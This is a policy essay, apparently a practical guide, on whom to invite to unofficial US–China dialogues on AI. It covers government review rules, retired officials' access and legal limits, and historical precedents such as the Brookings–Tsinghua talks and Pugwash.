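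The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026) requires employees who speak in an official capacity to keep to government policy and bars them from promoting "a personal point of view". Employees who speak in a personal capacity may give their own opinions, but they must say that the opinions are their own and may not claim to represent the department. They also need a review in advance if the subject touches current foreign policy, as AI talks with China always will. An invitation to a Track 1.5 meeting should therefore make clear that the official would attend in a personal capacity. Otherwise, the rules for official speech may apply, and she may be unable to go beyond government policy.

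Her supervisor and her bureau's public affairs officer review the request first. The Bureau of Global Public Affairs then has eight working days to respond about a planned appearance and five for remarks or talking points. It can take longer if another agency has an interest. She may not commit to anyone until she has the answer in writing. The department calls the result a completed review, not an approval, and can still discipline her for what she says. She can lose her job for skipping a required review.

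The rules also cover State Department employees on loan to other agencies, so an official working at the National Security Council may need the State Department's review. Ambassadors generally can't speak in a personal capacity about the country where they serve, so the American ambassador in Beijing can't normally join a US–China dialogue on AI as a private person.

Pentagon officials are harder to invite. The department suspended its participation in think-tank events in July 2025, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then set out a stricter process for outside events in a memo dated 15 September 2025. The memo emphasizes events with "broad audiences", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and a closed meeting of twenty people does not have a broad audience. Officials can refuse an organization they think has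 behaved unprofessionally, though Hegseth also wrote that hosts need not share the department's views. Before the memo, the department had already withdrawn military speakers at the last minute from events such as the Aspen Security Forum. Practice may have changed since these 2025 reports, but anyone who invites a serving officer would still be wise to have a substitute ready.

Under the federal ethics rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Teaching, speaking, and writing*, an official may not take a fee for speaking that relates to his official duties. This includes speaking invitations he received mainly because of his position, which is nearly always why a convener wants a serving official. The host can usually pay a career official's travel and hotel. For many senior political appointees, travel counts as payment too, so the agency has to accept it instead, under a specific law. An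 official may list his title only as one biographical detail among several, but an officer may use his rank. If a Chinese state university offers to pay for anything, the official should ask his agency's ethics office first, because the Constitution bars officials from accepting gifts from foreign governments without the consent of Congress.

Anyone with a security clearance also has reporting duties. They must report unofficial foreign travel before they leave, according to the Defense Logistics Agency. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* requires them to report any unofficial contact with a foreigner that involves an exchange of personal information, which may include swapping private phone numbers. These duties come with the clearance, so they can apply to advisers and consultants too.

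Much less is public about how Chinese ministries decide such requests. An American convener mostly has to ask the Chinese co-host which office must approve a request and how long that takes. The answer may change with relations between the two governments.

### Government advisers

Government advisers can carry messages almost as well as officials, and they can usually speak more freely. An adviser who is also a professor can lose the advisory post without losing her main income, and her listeners expect professors to have opinions. If a ministry dislikes what she said, it can explain, often truthfully, that she was speaking as a scholar.

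American rules are looser for many advisers than for regular officials. An adviser whom the State Department employs as a special government employee needs a review of personal remarks only if they concern a matter she is working on or has worked on in the past year of her current appointment. The department can exempt some advisory board members from review altogether, though they must still add the disclaimer and protect secret information. The ethics rule on fees is also looser for special government employees, especially those who serve no more than 60 days a year. Advisory committee members who represent an industry are generally not government employees, so these rules don't apply to them.

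Chinese advisers may have less freedom than this suggests, because the universities that pay their main salaries also answer to the party. But they may be the best way to reach officials. Someone like Xue Lan of Tsinghua could plausibly explain a technical concern to them better than a diplomat could.

It is hard to know whose idea an adviser is presenting. When she suggests a joint list of dangerous AI capabilities, the idea may be her own, her committee's or one that a ministry asked her to try. This uncertainty helps officials who want to float an idea, but it makes her remarks hard to report. A convener can ask her privately whether her committee would be surprised to hear the suggestion. Even a partial answer, such as "they would be very surprised" or "we have talked about it", can indicate whether the committee has discussed the idea.

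Advisers can also overrate their own access. A ministry may call an adviser twice a year and ignore what she says, or consult her about universities but not about security. Organisers may want to ask when an official last sought her opinion on AI, and on what issue.

### Four ways to involve an official

A full seat gives an official the most information. He hears the arguments in full, can ask questions, and sees things that a written summary leaves out, such as which Chinese delegate the others defer to. USIP used this form in its US–China project on avoiding crises, and says that Pentagon and State Department officials took part in a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing alongside a former chief of naval operations. A full seat also reduces candour the most, and it depends on an approval that may come late or not at all. It also tempts the other side to send someone equally senior with a statement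 to read. Officials can take part without government funding. Randa Slim seats serving officials with former officials and outside experts in her dialogue on the Middle East, but she refuses American government funds because they would ruin her standing in the region, as she explained in The Washington Diplomat's *Track II Diplomacy Practitioner Creates Space to Open Up Dialogue* (2016).

Observers listen to the sessions without speaking. They don't have to defend a position, so they have less need for instructions, and they can still talk with participants over lunch. Founders Pledge notes that official observers sometimes join meetings that are otherwise purely Track II. But a silent official taking notes may worry participants more than one who joins the discussion. An American diplomat who only observes must still go through the review, because attending is enough to require it. A convener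 who invites an observer should ask the other side beforehand whether it wants one too, and should introduce the observer by name.

An official can also attend only part of the meeting. If he comes for the first hour, he can explain what his government wants to know and then leave the experts to talk without him, but everyone from his country may spend the next two days agreeing with him. If he comes at the end, he avoids this problem and can question the participants about their conclusions, though by then they will have smoothed over their disagreements.

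A convener can leave officials out of the talks and brief them afterwards. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations says it brought former officials and experts from both countries to Guizhou, in southern China, for a Track II dialogue on security from 20 to 22 October 2025, and held separate meetings with senior Chinese officials alongside it. Nobody at such a dialogue has to speak in front of their own government. Officials may still want the results, and Slim says that they now come to her and ask for a report. But they hear the results second-hand, from someone who chose what to include and may favour one proposal, and they can't ask a Chinese engineer at the talks what he meant. A busy office may also cancel the briefing, so a convener should arrange it before the talks begin.

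Briefing officials is probably better than inviting them to a first meeting, or to one about how AI models fail, because they have little to add there and others will talk more without them. Inviting them makes more sense when the governments are already discussing something specific. For example, if the governments want to know whether a channel for AI incidents would work at night, the officials who would answer calls should attend, preferably one or two from each side.

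### Signs that it is going wrong

The easiest sign to spot is an official reciting his ministry's published positions, which participants could have read for themselves. Doing this once at the opening is normal. If he is still doing it on the second afternoon, or gives the same answer at dinner, he probably has instructions that a friendly setting won't change. Next time, the convener can invite him to a briefing instead, or ask his ministry for someone from a policy planning office, who may be freer to think aloud.

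Conveners tend to watch the official and miss other people falling silent. A young researcher who spoke freely on Monday may say nothing on Tuesday, after an official from her own country arrives. A colleague can keep a rough note of who speaks in each session, without recording what they say, and compare the sessions with and without officials. It also helps to ask a few people afterwards, one at a time, what they held back. Some may have been tired or had nothing to say about the topic, so one quiet session is weak evidence that the official's presence silenced them.

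The most dangerous failure happens after the meeting, when somebody reports a private remark as government policy. For example, a Chinese official might say over a drink that he personally sees no objection to joint tests of AI models, and a week later someone in Washington might write in a memo that Beijing will accept them. American officials may then build a proposal on the memo and feel deceived when China refuses, and the Chinese official may get into trouble.

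The exact wording of what officials say matters a great deal. There are at least two versions of what Milley told General Li Zuocheng in an official call in 2020. Founders Pledge quotes him as saying, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time". A source who knew about the conversations gave Axios a milder version, that both of them would know if war was coming. Critics treated the first version as a promise to warn an enemy. People will find it even harder to agree on what an official said informally, such as in a bar, when they are relying on someone's partial memory.

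Before people leave, a convener can ask the official which of his remarks he is happy for others to pass on and how they should describe them. This reduces the risk that others mistake his personal views for his government's position. Reports home should keep the agreed description, for instance "a personal view from someone who works on this", and leave out details that would identify him. Anyone who wants to act on a remark should first check with his government through official channels.

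## Inviting retired officials

Retired officials can say what they think about AI policy without asking a supervisor first. They also know how their government makes decisions, including which office drafts a proposal for a summit and which one tends to block it. But they can no longer act on what they hear in the talks, and it reaches the government only if a former colleague listens to them, believes them and passes it on.

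A retired official's knowledge of how his government prepares for a summit stays current longer than his knowledge of its view of AI, which may change within months of his leaving. Ryan Hass worked on China in the Obama White House and now directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he explained that Trump and Xi had announced an AI dialogue and expected to meet again in September, so their staffs would have to show some progress by then. He also called the 2024 Geneva talks "shambolic", because the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Hass didn't need anyone's approval to explain this, and a Chinese professor could learn a good deal from it about how Washington works.

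### How access fades

A retired official's access depends mostly on how long ago they left office, who has their old job, which party governs and whether they kept an advisory post. A convener can check all of these before sending an invitation.

American diplomats and military officers usually change posts every few years, so someone who left five years ago may never have worked with the people who now handle AI. Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she argued at an Asia Society event in July 2026 that talking to Chinese officials shows Washington where China is going with AI. Her experience is useful, but a convener who wants someone to carry a message would probably look for a more recent official. Chu also said that dialogue helps the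 United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese delegate who read this might decide that the Americans had come to find weaknesses, so it helps to check a candidate's recent public statements.

An official's retirement date can mislead, because some people keep up their contacts after leaving. Jack Shanahan retired from the Air Force around 2020, after serving as first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Four years later, his American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before unofficial talks in Thailand, and planned to meet them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. A convener can ask a candidate to arrange a similar meeting before the dialogue, since someone who can't get half an hour with their old office beforehand is unlikely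 to get it later.

A change of party can abruptly end a retired official's access to people in government, especially for political appointees, who leave with the president who chose them. Career diplomats and officers lose less access because many of their colleagues stay. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that during the transition he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue with China, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the security clearances of Sullivan, Antony Blinken and several other opponents, and to end their unescorted access to secure government buildings.

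The administration took up the idea in the spring of 2026. Officials told the newspaper that it did so because both capitals were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Sullivan had given the same advice to people he could reach more than a year earlier, with no visible effect.

Biden-era officials can still explain to Chinese participants how the earlier talks went and why they stalled, but these officials usually need help from someone the present administration trusts to get a message to it. A delegation with former officials from both parties, and one or two people who spent their careers in the civil service or the armed forces, should lose less access when a new administration takes office.

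An advisory post can preserve a former official's access, but the post can end suddenly, as when Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory committees in April 2025.

### Retirement in China

Because one party always governs China, retired Chinese officials do not lose their friends in government through elections, though they can lose them when a patron falls in a purge. They are also more likely than retired American officials to move to an institution that already works with their old ministry.

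Fu Ying has been a vice foreign minister, ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines, and chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She was also the founding chair of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs a long-standing dialogue on AI with Brookings. When the dialogue began in 2019, she was still a vice-chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, so she was only partly retired. An American who had left the State Department to teach at a university would have held no comparable official post.

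This kind of post gives a retired official a regular way to reach the government. According to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024), CISS and Brookings invited official observers to their dialogue and sent summary reports to government departments, so Fu did not have to rely on a friend reading her email. But an institution that needs the government's goodwill may also be careful about what its members say abroad. When a CISS delegation visited Geneva in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, briefed it on China's positions in international discussions of AI and encouraged it to keep taking part, according to CISS. Such briefings are fairly ordinary and don't prove that anyone gave instructions, but they are a reason for foreign listeners to ask which of a speaker's views are their own.

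A convener inviting a retired Chinese official should ask which institution he belongs to now, whether his post there is honorary, and which ministry reads the institution's reports. The same questions apply to retired Chinese military officers.

### The INHR talks

INHR, an American organization with a branch in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, run a dialogue on the safety of military AI. The participants include retired generals, diplomats, technical specialists and people from private companies. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) lists thirteen countries, including China, the United States, Russia, India and several in Europe. The hosts call the dialogue "trilateral", counting everyone outside China and the United States as one international group.

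DefenseScoop does not name the convener of the talks in Thailand in May 2024, but the place, month and subjects match those of INHR's talks. The Thailand talks took place at about the same time as the official AI talks in Geneva. Shanahan and a former senior official who spoke to DefenseScoop anonymously were on the American side. Both had joined after leaving government. The Americans wanted to finish a set of standards for testing military AI and start discussing the use of generative AI to make chemical or biological weapons.

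Some years earlier, participants had been working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan says they misunderstood each other until both sides put their definitions in writing. Where the Americans said "system", for example, the Chinese used a word that translates as "platform". The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, or HD Centre, published a draft code that resembles the one Shanahan describes, but it isn't certain that they are the same. The HD Centre's draft came from two years of discussion among academics and former officials, including Chinese and Americans.

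The anonymous official says the Chinese participants preferred general principles, so the Americans used invented cases to show why principles were not enough. In one, a faulty algorithm causes a "Green-Land" weapon to hit a "Blue-Land" aircraft and kill the pilot. Participants quickly saw that Blue-Land would not believe it was an accident unless Green-Land could show how it had tested the weapon. The exercise drew on the kind of experience former military and diplomatic officials have of how a government reacts when one of its pilots dies.

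One discussion of error rates did not go smoothly. A Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent, and the Americans asked whether he would accept a one-in-four risk of an accident. He replied, "One dead American?" The American who told the story thought the official may have been joking, but did not say whether he still held office. If the official was still serving, the session was really Track 1.5.

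The work on testing produced a white paper in December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes its 22 practices, which include testing systems in conditions close to real operations, planning for catastrophic errors, and retesting systems before using them somewhere new. The anonymous official had hoped for standards on investigating accidents, so that a country would trust its rival not to put a faulty weapon back into service. The final text says only that governments and international agencies "should consider" such standards. The delegations probably would not all have agreed to more, but this is still more specific than a general promise to use AI responsibly.

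The biology group that began in May 2024 met through 2025 in Geneva, Shanghai and online, and its members took part in their individual capacities. It produced twenty recommendations for governments, including rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA and a single office in each country to deal with other governments on AI and biological risks. Fourteen organizations endorsed them, including a biosecurity centre at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security. CNAS experts helped draft them, but CNAS does not endorse such documents as an institution.

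The organizers then presented the recommendations at a 45-minute public event in the UN's Geneva headquarters on 12 December 2025. According to INHR (2025), the speakers were Zhang Weiwen from Tianjin, Anita Cicero from Johns Hopkins, Lieutenant General R. S. Panwar from the United Service Institution of India, and Eric Richardson from INHR. The event may have reached some diplomats, but it is weaker evidence of transfer than the 2024 Pentagon meetings, where the team talked to the offices that deal with these weapons. Founders Pledge funded this dialogue, and its research on such dialogues is generally favourable to them.

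### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and CISS have met on AI and national security since October 2019. The dialogue grew out of a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum that July, when Brookings asked Fu whether the two institutions could hold one. Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, started it. The two teams met about twice a year, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for it, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

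Retired officials have mostly led the teams, while scholars have done much of the detailed work. Colin Kahl, under secretary of defence for policy in the Biden administration, had led the American delegation for about two years when he spoke at Brookings' public discussion *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* in January 2025. Other team members at the event were Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and the Chinese scholars Xiao Qian, Lu Chuanying and Dong Ting. Xiao said that CISS could call on nearly 30 Chinese experts, not all of whom attended every round.

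The teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it understood certain topics, including the ways AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, considers the memos on failures among the most useful things the teams produced. Those memos made it harder for either side to justify rushing its own weapons into service by arguing that the other didn't understand the dangers.

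Schneider wrote scenarios in which a reader could not tell which country had caused the accident. At first the teams discussed them on paper, and later Chinese and American members played on the same side in war games. The scenarios covered accidents with AI-enabled weapons, disinformation and the use of nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese teams took turns writing them, and Schneider noticed that each team's choice of subject showed what it feared most.

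The teams also spent a long time on vocabulary. They probably agreed on which words to define more often than on what the words meant. Xiao and Zhu say the two sides reached consensus on 25 terms but still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, however, contains separate American and Chinese glossaries, written in parallel so that each side could see what the other meant. The ninth round, in Munich on 18 February 2024, compared six terms using definitions that government agencies had already published. Members of both delegations later wrote a longer paper together, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson et al.).

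The dialogue continued after Trump returned to office. More than 30 members, including Kahl and Da Wei, the director of CISS, attended the thirteenth round in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), they discussed how to sort AI risks into levels, what "loss of control" means, and how AI affects nuclear weapons. They also played out scenarios about non-state groups and AI systems that behave inconsistently. More than 40 members met in Munich for the fourteenth round on 11 and 12 February 2026 and returned to several of these subjects, according to CISS (2026).

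Even a large team with senior former officials can say little about some subjects. In the 2025 discussion, a journalist asked how similar the two countries' military uses of AI were, and at first nobody answered. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. She could describe published American policies but was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones.

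### Why officials doubt these talks

Hass says he has heard scepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving it. He raised this with David Edelman, a former official who now runs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is a member of the American team.

Edelman accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that participants are not the government, and he doesn't think Track II can ever claim more access than Track I. But he argued that participants can explore where two governments' policies might overlap, and the governments can deny any connection with the result. He added that officials lack the time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every question, so they depend on outsiders who have it.

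The last argument is convincing, though an official with no time for a long dialogue won't read a long report about it either. A retired official can help because he knows how his old office likes to receive information. He might condense two days of talks into one page with one proposal and the likely Chinese objection.

Edelman also compared Track II with the groups of experts that the UN has used to discuss cyber security, whose conclusions governments can adopt or ignore. The comparison is limited because governments choose the members of those groups and have some reason to listen to them, whereas a convener chooses the members of an unofficial dialogue, and a serving official may not have heard of many of them.

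Hass added that progress over seven years had been "very jagged", with some rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and others that moved things forward quickly. An official who asks about a single round may therefore get a poor impression of the whole series. Hass and Edelman are defending a dialogue they belong to, and they mention few of the sceptics' reasons. Sullivan, who had no part in the dialogue, takes a position close to Edelman's. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he calls Track II valuable but says that nothing can replace direct talks between governments.

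### Who made the 2024 nuclear statement possible?

Biden and Xi's statement in Lima covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so an AI system could still help to detect a missile launch, for example. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would go much further. Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*).

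Shanahan told KPBS that the statement was possible only because of years of Track II talks on the subject. He may mean that the talks helped, or that the governments could not have agreed without them. There is reasonable evidence that they helped. Brookings reported in the spring of 2024, at least six months before Lima, that its team and the Chinese team already agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. CISS was sending reports to the Chinese government, so officials in Beijing could have known about this agreement.

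The talks may also have reduced Chinese suspicion of the idea. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. A Chinese scholar who had discussed the principle for years could have told a ministry that this proposal was not a trap.

The stronger claim is doubtful, partly because the principle did not start in these dialogues. The United States, Britain and France committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022. By May 2024 the United States was openly pressing China and Russia to do the same, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024).

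Sullivan writes that officials needed more than a year of negotiation to get the statement. China was sceptical, and because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, agreeing would show a difference between China and Russia. He praises Track II later in the article but does not credit it with the statement. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) attributes the statement to "a year of grinding diplomacy". This carries some weight because CNAS co-hosts the INHR talks and might have been expected to give them some credit.

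The other explanation, that the statement grew out of the official talks in Geneva, also looks weaker now. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Sullivan still thinks the talks mattered, because the two sides identified risks that needed more work.

Everyone who has described these events has a stake in a particular version. Sullivan was national security adviser during the negotiation. Shanahan is an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, according to its *An Inside Look at Track 2 AI Meetings* (2026). Kahl, who led the Brookings team, was more careful than Shanahan, saying only that the teams were proud to see the presidents endorse a principle the teams had agreed on.

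Track II probably made it easier for Beijing to agree, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the only thing that made the statement possible. The Americans already wanted the statement, so the question is why China accepted it. The best evidence would be a Chinese official's account of who advised the leadership in 2024 and what they had read.

The anonymous American in Thailand made the more modest claim that AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the 2023 summit without Track II, because officials first had to become comfortable with a complicated subject. This is easier to believe, since a retired official can more easily get a former colleague to look at an unfamiliar topic than change a government's position.

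### Secrecy and other duties after leaving

An American who has held a security clearance has a lifelong duty to protect the secrets he learned. A retired general who knows how an AI targeting system failed a test in 2019 can't describe the failure in 2026 unless the government has made it public. If he talks easily about every system except that one, a careful listener on the other side may also learn something from his silence.

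Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that talks on advanced AI could reveal what a country's systems can do, or spread knowledge of how to build dangerous ones. Retired officials pose a particular risk of revealing a country's capabilities because they may not remember which facts were secret. Invented scenarios help because a participant can discuss a faulty weapon from the fictional country of Green-Land without describing a real one.

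American law also limits what officials can do just after leaving office. Under section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, former senior officials cannot contact their old department for a year to seek official action on someone else's behalf. The highest officials must wait two years. Telling an old colleague what they heard in Beijing is probably safe, but bringing a think tank's recommendations and asking the department to adopt them may not be. During the first year, former senior officials also cannot help a foreign government influence American officials, so they should not agree to deliver a proposal for a Chinese ministry. They need a lawyer's advice before carrying messages.

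Retired officers of the regular U.S. armed forces still need permission to accept money from a foreign government, and the rule can cover speaking fees, travel and hotels. The simplest solution is for the American convener to pay these costs.

### The Logan Act

The Logan Act makes it a crime for an American to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat American measures. The maximum prison sentence is three years. Congress passed it in 1799 after George Logan, a Pennsylvania doctor and politician, went to Paris on his own to try to ease a naval conflict with France.

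In more than two centuries, prosecutors have obtained only two indictments and no convictions. The first indictment, in 1803, was against a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article calling for a separate western nation allied with France. The second, in 1852, was against a businessman who had written to Mexico's president about a railway project. Courts have never fully tested whether such a vague law is compatible with the right to free speech.

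The act matters mainly because people can be accused of breaking it. John Kerry, who had been Obama's secretary of state, admitted in 2018 that he had met Iran's foreign minister since leaving office. Trump called the meetings illegal and later said that Kerry should be prosecuted, but nobody charged him. A convener can therefore tell candidates that prosecution is very unlikely, though they could still lose a job or a relationship with the administration if they are accused.

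Ordinary discussion at a Track II meeting is far from what the law describes. It becomes riskier if a former official presses a Chinese official to accept particular terms, especially when the US government opposes them. He can protect himself by keeping the State Department informed and making no offers. If American officials have asked him to float an idea, he should record who asked and when, because the law applies only to people who act without authority.

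### When retired officials look like envoys

Several former American officials met the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, in New York in April 2023, more than a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The group included Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as well as Charles Kupchan and Thomas Graham. They talked for several hours, hoping to prepare the ground for negotiations. NBC News reported the meeting that July. *Good news*, a Responsible Statecraft commentary that welcomed the meeting, found no sign that the White House had endorsed it. The White House later said it had not encouraged the contacts.

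The commentary argues that such people do no harm because they are "not authorized to decide anything", but the other side may not know or believe that. Lavrov could reasonably have wondered whether Biden had sent them, and Ukrainians reading the news could have feared that Washington was negotiating without Ukraine. There is no public evidence that Lavrov mistook them for envoys. The commentary calls the meeting Track 1.5, though a foreign minister receiving visitors can hardly claim to be acting in a private capacity.

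A dialogue on AI can create the same confusion on a smaller scale. CISS's report on Dubai calls Kahl a former deputy secretary of defence, the second-highest post in the Pentagon and one rank above the job he held. Xiao and Zhu call John Allen an admiral. These are probably honest mistakes, but a Chinese official who reads that a former deputy secretary came to Dubai may expect more from the visit than Kahl could deliver. Before the other side publishes anything, conveners should check how it describes their members.

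When participants explain at the opening session what they cannot decide, former officials can add that they have no message from their government and cannot take one back on its behalf. They should repeat this if a Chinese host arranges a meeting with a minister, because the invitation may mean the host takes them for envoys. They should also be careful with photographs, because a former under secretary standing between two national flags looks official, whatever he said at the meeting.

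## Inviting experts without government ties

Few people will think an AI researcher who has never worked for a government is speaking for one. She can make suggestions at an unofficial meeting that would alarm people if a former under secretary made them, and she may be the only person there who has tested a model for dangerous abilities. But no government official will be expecting a report from her afterward.

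### What an expert brings and lacks

Governments find it hard to keep technical specialists, as Founders Pledge points out, and outside researchers can fill some of the gap. Guest and Williams list subjects that people can discuss without much risk to national security, including assessing a model's risks before release, letting outside auditors examine it, and spotting when a system starts to behave abnormally. A former diplomat can relay a briefing on these subjects but will struggle with follow-up questions.

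Technical work by one side can also prompt work by the other. Founders Pledge suggests that if one delegation keeps bringing long research reports on AI misuse, a delegation with none may start its own research to avoid embarrassment. It gives no example, but the idea is plausible.

An independent expert can also disagree with her own government in front of foreigners, which is harder for scientists sent by their governments. In 1959 American and Soviet specialists argued in official talks about how to detect underground nuclear tests. The Americans kept stressing the weaknesses of any monitoring system, while the Soviet scientists used the same data to defend their government's claim that monitoring would work. An expert without instructions can say that her government has misread the evidence, and foreign listeners have some reason to take her seriously because she isn't repeating its line.

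An independent expert's suggestions don't commit her government. If a Californian professor proposes that foreign inspectors test the largest American models, the White House doesn't have to disown the idea.

For the same reason, officials can easily ignore it. Someone who has never got a proposal past a defence ministry may not know which part the ministry will reject. If she recommends that both countries publish the location and size of their largest AI computing centres, other researchers may like the idea, but officials could object that it gives a rival a list of targets. Founders Pledge also warns that a dialogue can give one group of experts more status than the rest of their field, and that people may come to see the problem they describe as a foreign idea. It advises participants to say that they think a problem is important and ask what the other side thinks, rather than tell the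 other side what to do. It suggests that an ordinary scientific conference may be more suitable if the only aim is to solve a technical problem.

### Knowledge and access at Pugwash

The main precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. About twenty scientists attended the first one in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for such a meeting. The organizers invited people individually, often on a colleague's recommendation. Scientists from 25 countries had attended by the tenth conference in 1962, according to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020).

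Soviet participants needed official approval as well as an invitation, and the Communist Party leadership approved the four members of the first Soviet delegation. Its head, Aleksandr Topchiev, was a senior official of the Academy of Sciences and reported to the Academy's governing body a month after he returned. Another member, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as a translator and also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

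Founders Pledge cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who found that American scientists at times knew the risks in detail but were not close to policymaking, while Soviet scientists knew less but had better access. Soviet secrecy explains part of the difference in knowledge, since Moscow guarded even basic figures on the military balance so closely that Soviet moderates relied on foreign contacts for them. Centralized power helped Soviet scientists, because an idea the general secretary supported could prevail despite strong opposition from the military and the arms industry.

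In the debate over missile defence, American knowledge and Soviet access probably worked together. American scientists had concluded that missile defences would push the other side to build more missiles and tempt both sides to strike first in a crisis. They made this case to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in smaller meetings that grew out of it. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

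There is very little record of what the Soviet scientists told their leaders. The leaders may have wanted a treaty for its own sake, doubted that the defences would work, or heard the argument from American officials. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, argues that the scientists' efforts were important. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, are more cautious. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly, but that its informal methods and the many records still secret make its influence hard to judge.

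A convener of AI talks can't assume that the same division exists today. China has leading AI developers of its own, so its researchers depend less on Americans for knowledge. Founders Pledge sees a structural resemblance between the Chinese and Soviet systems, but it calls the relevance of the Soviet experience a major uncertainty.

### The black box proposal

By 1962 the main obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests was that instruments could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In November 1961 Moscow had withdrawn its offer of three inspections, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

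Pugwash held two conferences in England in 1962, in Cambridge in August and in London in September. *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) describes them as very different in purpose and character. Three American and three Soviet scientists who had attended that year proposed using "black boxes", sealed instruments that would record tremors automatically inside the Soviet Union. Because the boxes would need no staff, they might reduce the need for foreign inspectors.

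The proposal reached governments within a few months. On 22 November the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that it deserved careful consideration but had limitations and would not remove the need for verification (Hansard 1962). By 19 December the Soviet government had offered to place three boxes on its territory and give international staff access to them. A British minister replied, according to Hansard, that negotiators in Geneva were trying to find out what Moscow had in mind, and that some inspections would still be necessary.

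The Soviet scientists' access may explain this speed. Or officials in Moscow may have approved the idea before the scientists put their names to it. In that case, the Soviet side was floating an official idea, and only the Americans were speaking for themselves.

The talks then stalled over the number of inspections. In January 1963 the Soviet Union agreed to three a year, and the United States lowered its demand from between 10 and 12 to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Neither side would go further. That August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, so it did not require inspectors or boxes.

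Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, nevertheless credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. Founders Pledge agrees that the proposal helped move the stalled talks. This seems fair, since Moscow had offered to accept foreign-monitored instruments on its soil a year after rejecting all inspections. But the scientists had solved only the technical part of the dispute. They couldn't settle how much access Moscow would tolerate or how much uncertainty Washington would accept.

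Pugwash's own claims about its influence need more caution. Its newsletter, Pugwash (1964), states that there was little doubt its discussions had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations in 1962, and points to the close match between ideas at its conferences and at the official talks in Geneva. The ideas may also have matched because Soviet delegates brought their government's ideas to the conferences.

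### Cyrus Eaton's money

Russell and his colleagues wanted donors who would set no conditions but struggled to find them. They eventually accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist from Cleveland, to pay for a conference at his lodge in Pugwash. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) describes how much they came to rely on him. He alone funded the first two conferences, and his assistant, Betty Royon, ran the office with her staff, who processed nearly 1,000 pages of documents at the second conference. In 1959 the scientists met in Baden, near Vienna, without his money or staff, but the meeting was poorly organized, and they returned to Pugwash weeks later.

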